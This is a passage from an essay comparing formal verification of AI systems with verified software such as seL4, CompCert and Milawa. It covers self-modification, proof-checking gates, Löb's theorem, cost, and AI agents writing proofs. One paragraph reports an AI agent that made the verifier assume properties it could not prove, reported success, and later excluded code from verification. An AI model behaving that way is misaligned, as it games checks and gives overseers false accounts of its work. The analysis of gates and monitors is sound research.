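Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind together. This may be harmless as far as anyone knows, but the same help could be dangerous if a new pathogen later appears that relies on a similar interaction. Whether the AI's action is acceptable therefore depends on facts that are unknown or don't exist yet.

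An AI can also change the environment it was verified for. Großmann cites research on software that predicts where crime will happen. The police send more officers to an area, so they record more crime there. They feed those records back into the software, which leads them to send even more officers. AI systems might even change people's values. A proof that a system meets a specification written in 2026 would still be valid in 2036, but people might no longer want the system to meet that specification.

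These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove an advanced AI harmless. They distinguish AI from ordinary software less sharply than they may seem to, because every verification result has conditions. CompCert's theorem depends on a formal definition of C, and seL4's on a model of the processor. Ammann writes that for AI too, as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully. People can check these better for ordinary software than for AI. They can compare the definition of C with a published standard and run millions of tests, but they have no standard for harm, and some mistakes in a model of society would become visible only after the damage.

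The lack of a specification meets one condition for treating AI differently from other software, because it blocks a proof about a particular system. Nobody can state the theorem that a given AI is harmless until somebody defines harm. But the same is true of a compiler, since CompCert's proof covers faithful translation and doesn't show that the compiled programs are harmless. The obstacle therefore depends on the property being proved rather than the kind of program. It matters more for AI because harmlessness is what people most want to prove about it.

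The gap is separate from computability and would remain even if people had a device that always determined correctly whether a program halts. With it, they could compute the function Harm as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. They would alter the program so that it halts when it is about to call HarmHumans() and otherwise runs forever, then use the device to check whether the altered program halts. The impossibility proof would no longer apply. But people still wouldn't know whether their definition of harm was a good one, whether pilots would respond within five seconds, or what a reader would do with a piece of advice. All of Großmann's objections to the specification and the world model would remain.

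Undecidable questions could still arise through the world model, because the world contains computers. For example, an AI might press a button on a machine that injures somebody only if a certain program halts. As with the motor connected to seL4, the designers can avoid having to determine whether the program halts by forbidding the AI to press such buttons, including some that would be harmless.

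## Self-modification

The proof about the summing loop assumes that the loop's code doesn't change while it runs. If one pass could overwrite `s = s + A[i]` with an arbitrary instruction, the proof would no longer hold for the next pass. An AI that rewrites its own code or parameters raises the same problem on a larger scale. A proof about its current program applies only until the first rewrite, after which the AI may be running a program that nobody has checked.

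Self-modification is a stronger objection than the earlier ones because it seems to meet both conditions for a disanalogy. Engineers don't normally let a compiler or kernel redesign itself, and the objection concerns one particular system rather than all programs.

### Safety after the next change

Gumbau Mezquita turns the objection into a theorem. A transition operator, written Φ, is an algorithm that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its successor. A system that starts as program x₀ next becomes x₁ = Φ(x₀), then x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on. The theorem applies to any Φ that meets these requirements:

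- What the successor computes depends only on what the current program computes, not on how somebody wrote it.
- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

By Theorem 7, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem. Whether a program matches its successor in this way depends on what the program computes. A program that never returns anything matches its successor, and a safe program with an unsafe successor does not, so the property is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as Rice's theorem applied "one level up".

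According to Corollary 4, no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe, and lasting certification is possible only once a system stops changing what it computes. Gumbau Mezquita regards such a system as narrow, and so concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever".

### A program that never stops changing

Theorem 7 is correct, but the corollary doesn't follow from it. The theorem covers all programs, including those whose safety is unknown. Predicting the successor of a program already known to be safe may be much easier.

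In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and Φ turns each program into a successor that answers only when the input is 0. Theorem 7 applies to this Φ. But every safe program has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about the successor of every program known to be safe.

The first conclusion is true for other choices of Φ. Suppose the successor, given a number n, runs the original program on every input from 0 to n and hangs if any result is 0. Otherwise, it returns the original program's answer for n. If the original program answers every input, the successor also does so if and only if the original never returns 0. No algorithm can decide, for every program that answers every input, whether it ever returns 0. This rules out a general checker for successors, but there may still be a proof about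 a particular system.

The second conclusion can be false even when Φ meets all the requirements. Let a program be safe if it returns an even number for every input, and let Φ turn any program p into this one:

```
successor(y):
    if p(0) = 0:
        return 1
    return p(y) + 2
```

The successor's output depends only on p's output. If p never returns anything, neither does the successor. A program that always returns 0 is safe, but its successor always returns 1. By Theorem 7, therefore, no algorithm can decide for every program whether this change preserves the program's status.

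Now suppose the first version of a program always returns 2, the second always returns 4, the third always returns 6, and so on. The first version always returns the same positive even number. If any version does this, so does the next, because its number is larger by two. All the versions are therefore safe, although no two compute the same thing. Like the proof about the summing loop, this proof uses an invariant, but the invariant holds from version to version instead of from pass to pass.

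A proof can also cover successors that nobody can predict. This matters because a defender of the corollary could fairly criticize the example by pointing out that this system's future is easy to predict, whereas nobody can predict how an advanced AI will redesign itself.

### Replacing a program only when a proof arrives

Suppose the current program may propose any successor it likes, but a separate piece of code, the gate, decides whether to install it:

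```
p = a program already proved safe
repeat forever:
    run p on the next input
    if p has proposed a successor q with a proof d:
        if Check(q, d):
            p = q
```

A program is safe if it meets a fixed specification for every input. Check is a sound proof checker, so it accepts d only if d proves that q is safe.

The invariant is that p is safe. It holds at the start. In each round, p either stays the same or becomes a program that Check has accepted, which must be safe because Check is sound. So every version that runs is safe, even though what the system computes can keep changing forever. This is true however the proposals are generated, even if the AI is much more capable than the checker and is trying to deceive it.

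The argument assumes that p can't alter the gate. Isolation can ensure this, for example if the gate runs on seL4 and p has no capability for the gate's memory. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software for running AI agents that includes a self-modification loop. It reports a machine-checked proof that nothing can bypass the loop's controls, although the proof covers a model of the software rather than its code.

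Theorem 7 doesn't apply to this system, because it requires that some safe program have an unsafe successor, and the gate never replaces a safe program with an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if Φ permits only a small, fixed set of harmless changes, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. The gate is less restrictive, because it permits any change that comes with a valid proof.

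Gumbau Mezquita also considers requiring proofs, but objects that re-certification has no general guarantee of correctness. No algorithm can correctly decide the safety of every successor, but the gate only has to recognise valid proofs, and people have verified programs that do this.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects that verification takes time, so a new version may act before anyone has finished checking it. This happens only if the system switches first and checks afterwards. The gate delays the upgrade, but the old version can keep working during the check.

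In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for the same approach in programming languages that let a program inspect and modify itself. If every modification must carry a proof, programmers can prove properties of the whole system. Amin suggests this could offer new ways to organise self-improving systems.

### The price is that the gate refuses some safe successors

The gate accepts a program only on finite evidence and never accepts an unsafe one, so it is a sound certifier of the kind Pérez-Acle studied. If the specification forbids some action, there is a safe program that the gate never accepts.

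The gate misses infinitely many safe modifications. If it missed only finitely many, somebody could add them by hand, and the result would be a sound certifier that missed none, which is impossible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that, under its measure of performance, any gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements.

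They also use Melo and colleagues' trick against alignment verifiers to construct an update that a given gate gets wrong. The update runs the gate on itself and is better than the current program only if the gate rejects it. A sound gate therefore has to reject it and miss an improvement.

Moser and colleagues rule out several ways around this. A program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals also fails, because the proposals can depend on which one it will pick. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because someone could turn it into a gate that is always right by working through every possible sequence of coin flips to calculate its exact chance of accepting each update.

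None of this prevents a system from improving indefinitely. The gate can accept infinitely many successors, and if it rejects a design, the AI can look for a better proof or a similar design that is easier to prove safe. Moser and colleagues say that their results do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also limits the scope of its theorem on certifying an unbounded future, and treats procedures that may abstain separately.

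### Verified software that changes its own code

Engineers have verified software that changes its own code. A computer keeps instructions and data in the same memory, so a program can write new instructions and then execute them. Operating systems do this when they load programs, and web browsers do it to run JavaScript quickly.

Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, developed a logic for proving properties of programs that change their own code. Earlier methods assumed that the code in memory never changes. The new logic treats code as ordinary data, so a proof must establish which instruction is in memory each time the processor is about to execute one. They proved in Coq that a program that satisfies the logic's rules never gets stuck, however often it rewrites itself. Their examples include a boot loader, the program that loads an operating system when a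 computer starts.

For example, suppose the summing loop rewrites `s = s + A[i]` as `s = A[i] + s` on one pass and changes it back on the next. The old proof still works once the invariant also states that the memory for the loop's body holds one of these two instructions.

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while running it, then executes the code it has just written. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), verified one for a small language with eight instructions, which work on a stack of numbers. This program in the language finds the greatest common divisor of the two numbers on top of the stack:

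```
0: jump to 6 if the top two are equal
1: jump to 4 if the first is less than the second
2: subtract the second from the first
3: jump to 0
4: swap the top two
5: jump to 0
6: stop
```

Starting with 6 and 4, for example, it produces 2 and 4, then 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, and stops with 2 on top.

Myreen's invariant relates a run of the original program to the state of the processor. The processor must have the same stack of numbers as the program, its memory must contain machine code equivalent to the program, and it must be about to execute the code for the program's next instruction. Myreen proved that every step of the original program preserves this relation. The final theorem is that if the original program stops and there is enough memory, the compiler's machine code also stops, with the same numbers on the stack.

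A second version translates each instruction only when a run first needs it. The generated code can call the code generator, which may then alter the code that called it. The invariant for this version also requires that the generator is still in memory and that its record of what it has translated is accurate. A real processor may execute an old copy of an instruction from its cache after the program has changed the original in memory, and Myreen's model of the processor covers this case.

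Candle, a verified version of the theorem prover HOL Light, shows that such proofs also work on a larger scale. Users type in new code, and the CakeML compiler, running inside Candle, translates and executes it immediately. Candle's developers proved that every fact the system exports is true in higher-order logic, whatever code users enter. The proof works because only a small verified part of Candle can create theorems, so new code has to use that part to create one.

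Verified software such as Myreen's compiler and Candle already changes itself, running code that its designers didn't individually predict. But the designers did decide how that code would be produced, and the part that enforces the rules stays fixed. An AI that redesigned itself might try to replace that part too.

### Replacing the proof checker

If the gate's checker can change, the invariant has to be that the current program is safe and the current checker is sound. The old checker then has to approve the new one.

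The theorem prover Milawa replaces its own proof checker with successively more powerful ones. According to the project's web page, *Milawa*, it begins with a simple checker A, short enough for mathematicians to verify by reading it. A then verifies a more powerful checker B, which verifies C, and so on. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how the system makes these replacements one after another when it starts up. The early checkers add rules for simple logic, and later ones can rewrite whole formulas in a single step. By the eleventh level, users can write proofs using high-level tactics.

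Whenever checker B accepts a proof of a formula, there must also be a proof of that formula that checker A would accept. A can check that this condition holds without assuming that A itself is sound. If A never accepts a falsehood, then neither do B, C and the rest. The later checkers can't prove any formula that was unprovable before, but the proofs they accept can be much shorter.

Davis and Myreen also verified the starting point. Using HOL4, another theorem prover, they proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of its kernel follow that logic, and that Jitawa, the software that runs the kernel, executes it correctly. Jitawa includes a just-in-time compiler and has 8,200 lines of verified machine code, plus 200 lines of unverified C. Their main theorem is that Milawa, when run on Jitawa, proves only true statements, no matter how users replace its checker.

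### Why a checker can't vouch for its own logic

Milawa's designers avoided asking A to prove that everything A accepts is true, and Löb's theorem explains why this matters. Let T be a proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs, and write □φ for the statement that T proves φ. To trust itself about φ, T would have to prove □φ → φ, which means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem is:

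> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Such a sentence can be constructed with the same kind of self-reference that lets a program contain its own text.

1. Suppose □ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ, because that is equivalent to ψ. T also proves □ψ, since it can verify its own proof of ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ. This whole argument can take place inside T, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
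2. We assumed that T proves □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
3. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. It can then also prove □ψ, and with step 2 it proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". A system T can prove □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true) only if it can prove φ. If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

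*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to AI and calls the resulting problem the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it needs □φ → φ for actions it hasn't yet considered. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to approve each of its successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable one.

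The agent could reason in a stronger system that proves T sound. But its successor, which uses T, could trust only agents that use a still weaker system, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this obstacle in their formal setting, but how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when reasoning with probabilities remained an open problem.

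The obstacle doesn't affect the fixed gate. A proof that q is safe is about q's answers, not the proofs that q or its successors might later accept. People outside the system establish that the checker is sound, so the AI doesn't have to. The obstacle arises when q chooses its own successors, because q's safety then depends on whether the proofs it relies on are correct.

Moser and colleagues describe the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, as able to rewrite any part of its own code once an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goals. Löb's theorem is an obstacle when the benefit of a rewrite depends on the new version's own proofs being right, but not when the machine can prove the benefit directly.

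Researchers have proposed other partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adds a notion of "assertibility" to arithmetic, which lets a reasoner affirm a form of its own soundness without an ordinary proof that whatever it proves is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two that avoid this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also tried to make such reasoning practical in a proof assistant. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, noted that this work apparently lacked a working checker for proofs within the formal system, which self-updating programs would need.

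An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't face the obstacle in the same form. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches results in which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

Verified software has the same limit. Higher-order logic can't prove its own soundness without further assumptions, so the developers of the theorem prover Candle had to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists. Davis and Myreen used a stronger logic to prove that Milawa's logic is sound. People accept such assumptions for theorem provers and could accept them for an AI's checker. If the AI tried to add an axiom that the old checker couldn't justify, people would have to decide whether to accept it.

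### Tests instead of proofs

Current self-improving systems don't usually require proofs. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that they typically edit their code and keep changes that raise benchmark scores. The risk of a mistake accumulates with each update. If each update has an independent 0.1% chance of being disastrous, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 updates is about 63%. Yudkowsky gives this accumulating risk as the main reason to be interested in proofs. If the axioms are true and the checker works, a proof adds no separate risk at each step.

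*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests of whether an update improves a specified measure. To limit the total risk of error, it requires stronger evidence as updates accumulate. For instance, the allowed error probability might be 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous value for each one after that. The chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, if the tests are valid.

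The evidence required for each new update keeps growing, so the system may reject more and more good ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, analyses this for gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe from features that safe and unsafe updates share. Let δ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe update. Under Scrivens's assumptions, the chance that it accepts a safe one is at most

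> C · δ^β,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. Suppose that β is 3/4 and the gate lowers δ to 1/n² at the n-th update. The total risk is then finite. But the chance of accepting a safe update is at most C/n^1.5, and these chances add up to only about 2.6 × C over an unlimited number of updates. The system therefore almost certainly stops improving at some point. This holds for the usual ways of reducing δ, though not for some that reduce it very slowly.

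Scrivens shows that a gate which accepts only updates proved safe escapes this limit. A simple gate of this kind uses a bound on how fast behaviour changes. If the current system is at least 6 units away from unsafe behaviour, and its behaviour changes by at most 3 units for each unit of change in its parameters, then any update of less than 2 units is safe. The updated system may be closer to unsafe behaviour, so the safe distance must be recalculated after each update.

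In a GPT-2 experiment with 147,456 adjustable parameters, a gate of this kind accepted about 35% of the safe updates and none of the unsafe ones. The guarantee depended on an estimate of how fast behaviour changes, so it wasn't a complete proof. Scrivens obtained guarantees without such estimates for up to 17,408 parameters.

A gate can also approve a series of updates that makes a system worse, even if it measures every score perfectly. Moser and colleagues describe a test with a time limit. Here is their construction for four tasks:

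| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each update raises the test score but lowers the number of tasks the system would eventually get right, without any attempt to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

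A gate that requires proofs prevents this decline in anything its specification covers. If the specification requires correct answers to all four tasks, the gate rejects the second version. But anything the specification leaves out could still get worse with every update.

### How far the parity goes

Self-modification doesn't distinguish AI from other software in how these proofs apply. Some verified software already changes its own code, and the theorem prover Milawa even replaces its own proof checker. Theorem 7 rules out a general checker for successors, but not a proof that covers every version of one system. Löb's theorem limits what a particular system can prove about itself, but it applies to theorem provers as much as to AI.

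A self-modifying AI would still differ greatly from Milawa in practice. Milawa's designers planned its sequence of checkers and prepared the proofs before anyone ran it. An AI that redesigned itself would have to find a new proof for each successor. If the successor were a large neural network, the AI would have to solve the problems of unexplained parameters and incomplete specifications again at every update.

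## Whether the real difference is cost

An AI that had to prove each of its upgrades safe would need a long series of proofs, and a single proof about a large program has often taken people years. This suggests a middle position in which the parity argument is right about computability, but proving anything important about an AI system takes far more work than proving a compiler correct. CSER allowed for this view when it conceded that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice.

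Regehr, who helped develop the compiler-testing tool Csmith, made a similar complaint about ordinary software in a blog post, writing that verification costs too much for what it brings and that the problem "isn't that we cannot formally verify software". Regehr estimated that verification had probably multiplied the cost of projects such as CompCert and seL4 by well over ten. For many other projects, Regehr wrote, the multiplier "might as well be infinity", because nobody knew how to verify something like Microsoft Word.

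### Proofs written by hand

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says that as of 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, and had taken 20 person-years of work. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years, not counting the frameworks that other projects could reuse, and adds that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

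CompCert took less work. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), Leroy's account of the compiler's later stages, reports about 37,000 lines of Coq and two person-years. The compiler made up 14% of those lines and the proof scripts 44%. Most of the rest were specifications and statements of lemmas. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) gives 42,000 lines and three person-years over five years for the whole CompCert project.

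Lines of proof are only a rough guide to effort. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) describes a year-long project to prove that a compiler doesn't introduce timing leaks. One person spent 18 hours a week for 38 weeks adapting an existing compiler proof and added fewer than 1,000 lines to it. Most of the year went into looking for the right specification and proof strategy.

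Larger systems are also disproportionately harder to verify. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. At seL4's rate per line, verifying 10 million lines of a mainstream operating system would take about 23,000 person-years. If the specification grew in proportion to the code, the square law would raise that to about 26 million person-years. In theory, engineers could get back to 23,000 by dividing the system into seL4-sized modules and verifying each separately. Heiser calls this kind of saving highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original.

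Unsurprisingly, few programs have such proofs. Kleppmann writes that verification is uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft, and guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write proofs like seL4's. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also calls verified software the exception, and attributes this to the need to write proofs by hand. Neither source gives a percentage, but the C code that the seL4 team had verified by 2009 is less than a thousandth of the size of one mainstream operating system.

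So if a high cost is what puts AI beyond verification, it has put most ordinary software there too.

### Lines of code and parameters

A parameter isn't equivalent to a line of code, so estimating the work of verifying an AI model from its parameter count means little. Such an estimate makes AI models look much harder to verify than operating systems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts closed models such as GPT-4 at hundreds of billions of parameters. At half a working day each, verifying 200 billion parameters would take about 450 million person-years.

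Somebody chose each line of C for a reason that the proof has to capture, whereas a parameter is a number that an instruction uses. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights. The code can be a single line, although the layer has a million parameters. A proof that the layer never reads outside the table doesn't depend on any of the weights. A proof that its outputs stay below some limit may depend on all of them, but a computer can calculate a bound with about a million multiplications, in a fraction of a second, so nobody has to think about the weights one at a time.

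The comparison can also make networks look easier to verify than they are. Programmers divide a large program into functions with separate tasks, and can usually explain a line by looking at the lines around it. Nobody can explain a single weight without considering many others, and a trained network doesn't come with a list of modules and their specifications. If Heiser is right about how verification effort grows, this lack of modules may matter more than the number of parameters.

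### How often hard cases turn up

Undecidability would make verification much more costly if ordinary programs often behaved like the ones in the impossibility proofs. Pérez-Acle's experiments give some idea of how often they do. About 1.6% of the 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, meaning that they would eventually perform a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle ran each program for a fixed number of steps, approved it if it had not performed a forbidden action by then, and counted the unsafe programs that were approved.

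An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Any fixed limit gets less reliable as programs grow, but unsafe random programs rarely run for long before they do something unsafe.

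Longer tests didn't remove every kind of error. Pérez-Acle also looked for leaks by running each program with two different secrets and comparing the public outputs. At every limit from 64 steps upwards, this test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that didn't leak, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the wrongly rejected programs at two of the longer limits. All of them produced the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one output was longer than the other.

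Programs written to defeat a checker are much harder to check. Suppose a program counts as safe if it does nothing forbidden in its first T steps. This is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program can't be much faster than that in the worst case. If one were, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden action within the T steps if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing otherwise, so that either verdict would be wrong.

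One checker in the experiments simulated a program for half the step limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, it approved, after 513 steps, the program written to defeat it, which then misbehaved at step 515. Pérez-Acle tried seven checkers that stopped before the full limit, and each was wrong every time about the program written to defeat it.

This theorem is about how much computation verification takes, but it doesn't establish the middle position. Like the theorems about computability, it doesn't show that any particular AI system is hard to verify, and it applies equally to compilers. It also doesn't cover checkers that may decline to answer, which can be fast and still never approve a bad program.

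### Which programs trained systems resemble

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones, but warns that the experiments don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave. The result's reassurance therefore depends on whether AI systems are more like typical programs or adversarial ones.

The low error rates for random programs are a poor guide to how well testing works on AI, because trained networks are not chosen at random. Training rules out nearly all possible parameter settings and keeps one that does well on the examples, so a system that misbehaved almost immediately would probably be rejected. The remaining faults are more likely to appear late or on unusual inputs. Short tests are worst at finding such faults, and Pérez-Acle's random programs seldom had them.

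A trained network also doesn't resemble CompCert, which its developers designed to be provable. And it isn't normally adversarial in Pérez-Acle's sense, because it doesn't run its verifier on itself and do the opposite. But developers can unintentionally make a system more adversarial. If they keep training a model until it passes a check, they select for anything that passes, including behaviour that exploits the check's weaknesses. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports a related problem with an AI agent meant to write verified code. When it couldn't prove certain properties, it inserted instructions telling the verifier to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead.

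A person reviewing the work caught the agent's first evasion. An adversarial system can't get a false result approved if the proof checker is sound and nobody can weaken the theorem, but it may get one past tests. As AI systems become more adversarial, developers can rely less on methods that take little effort, such as testing, and the effort that proofs require matters more.

### AI systems that write proofs

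That cost has fallen quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own machines, to write proofs for seL4. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result, from GPT-4, was 27.06% on a different set of 340 theorems, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a small language model with older proof tools. The model suggests the next step of a proof, and the proof assistant Isabelle tries it. Other tools repair steps that fail and discard steps that lead to a statement with a counterexample. The search then continues from the most promising partial proof. This method proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark, where an earlier system proved less than 10%. When experts used it as an assistant,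 it reduced their proof-writing effort by 79.8% on average.

Both systems worked on theorems that people had already stated, and could draw on a library of related lemmas. Much of the seL4 team's original work had gone into deciding what to prove and how to divide it into manageable pieces.

AI agents can now do much of that work too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. xv6 wasn't designed to be verified, and its kernel runs on several processor cores at once, which seL4's proofs don't yet cover. The main theorem covers the machine code of the kernel and of seven programs that run on it. It implies, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. During the verification,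 the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs.

| Project | Program | Specifications and proofs | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert's later stages, 2009 | about 5,000 lines | about 32,000 lines | 2 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines of proof | 11 to 20 person-years |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines | 1.27 million lines | two researchers for 102 days |

The agents wrote about 190 lines for each line of the xv6 kernel, compared with 23 for seL4, although the total includes proofs about the processor and the user programs. Yet the project took less than one person-year, even if both researchers worked on it every day. The researchers spent under $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also rented several computers.

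Keeping the proofs up to date also took little time. Almost any change to xv6's source code moved addresses throughout the machine code and broke proofs that referred to them, but the agents typically repaired those proofs in about 35 minutes.

The comparison with seL4 isn't entirely fair, because the xv6 theorem covers less in some respects. It limits what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything. It also has no equivalent of seL4's confidentiality theorem, which shows that one program can't learn another's secrets.

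Philipp's agents wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software. Automatic solvers proved all but a few of the 49,280 conditions that the verifier generated from the code, and the agents proved the rest with the proof assistant Isabelle. Philipp estimates that the project took 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable work by hand. The estimate rests on one encryption scheme, which had taken a junior developer about six weeks and took the agents about six hours of supervision. For most modules, the proofs rule out only run-time errors such as overflows and don't show that the code computes the right result.

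Even so, the effort needed to verify a few thousand lines of systems code has fallen far enough that person-year figures from 2009 are no longer a sensible basis for predicting what people will be able to verify.

### When the shortest proof is too long

Methods that make proofs easier to find help only if a proof of manageable length exists. A manageable proof may be longer than one would expect. A 24-core machine takes about 81 minutes to build and check the entire xv6 development, which has 1.6 million lines including generated files. At the same rate, a proof with one line for each of 200 billion parameters would take about 19 years to check, or about a week on 1,000 such machines. A company that can afford to train a model of that size could probably afford to check such a proof.

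Proof length becomes a problem if it grows much faster than the number of parameters, as it does when a proof has to treat every combination of active neurons separately. AI agents could help search for explanations of a network that make shorter proofs possible. But if the network's behaviour depends on many small irregularities, there may be no short explanation.

### Specifications and models of the world

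AI also reduces the work that some specifications take. In the xv6 project, the agents wrote most of the specifications for individual functions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to check all of these carefully, because any error that mattered would make the proof of the main theorem fail.

No such check exists for the main theorem. Its statement depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions written for the project and on a formal model of the processor. People have to check that these mean what they should. At one stage, the theorem about recovering from crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The proof was valid but did not show whether files survive a crash. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it when they asked whether the project was finished.

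They also report that agents were poor at inventing useful abstractions. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without making progress, until the researchers stopped it and gave it a more precise goal. Changing existing specifications took longer than any other part of the work.

Philipp describes a mistake that no proof could have caught, because nobody had specified the property it violated. An agent implemented SSH, a protocol for secure connections, but swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. The code passed all the verifier's checks. The error surfaced when the program failed to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Because a published standard gave the correct formula, it was clear which program was wrong.

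Models of the world also still take a lot of work to build. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 test cases to compare their model of the computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model assumed that a disk handles requests in the order it receives them, but the emulator sometimes changed the order. They had to correct the model and revise the proofs that depended on it. Engineers can't always look up the right behaviour, because the datasheets for hardware devices are often incorrect or incomplete, as Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney notes in an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026). Murphy's group therefore derives its specifications from the hardware's design.

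That approach works for a device whose complete design is available, and a test on real hardware can reveal a mistake in minutes. Someone modeling how people will respond to an AI's advice has no such design to consult, and testing the model could take years.
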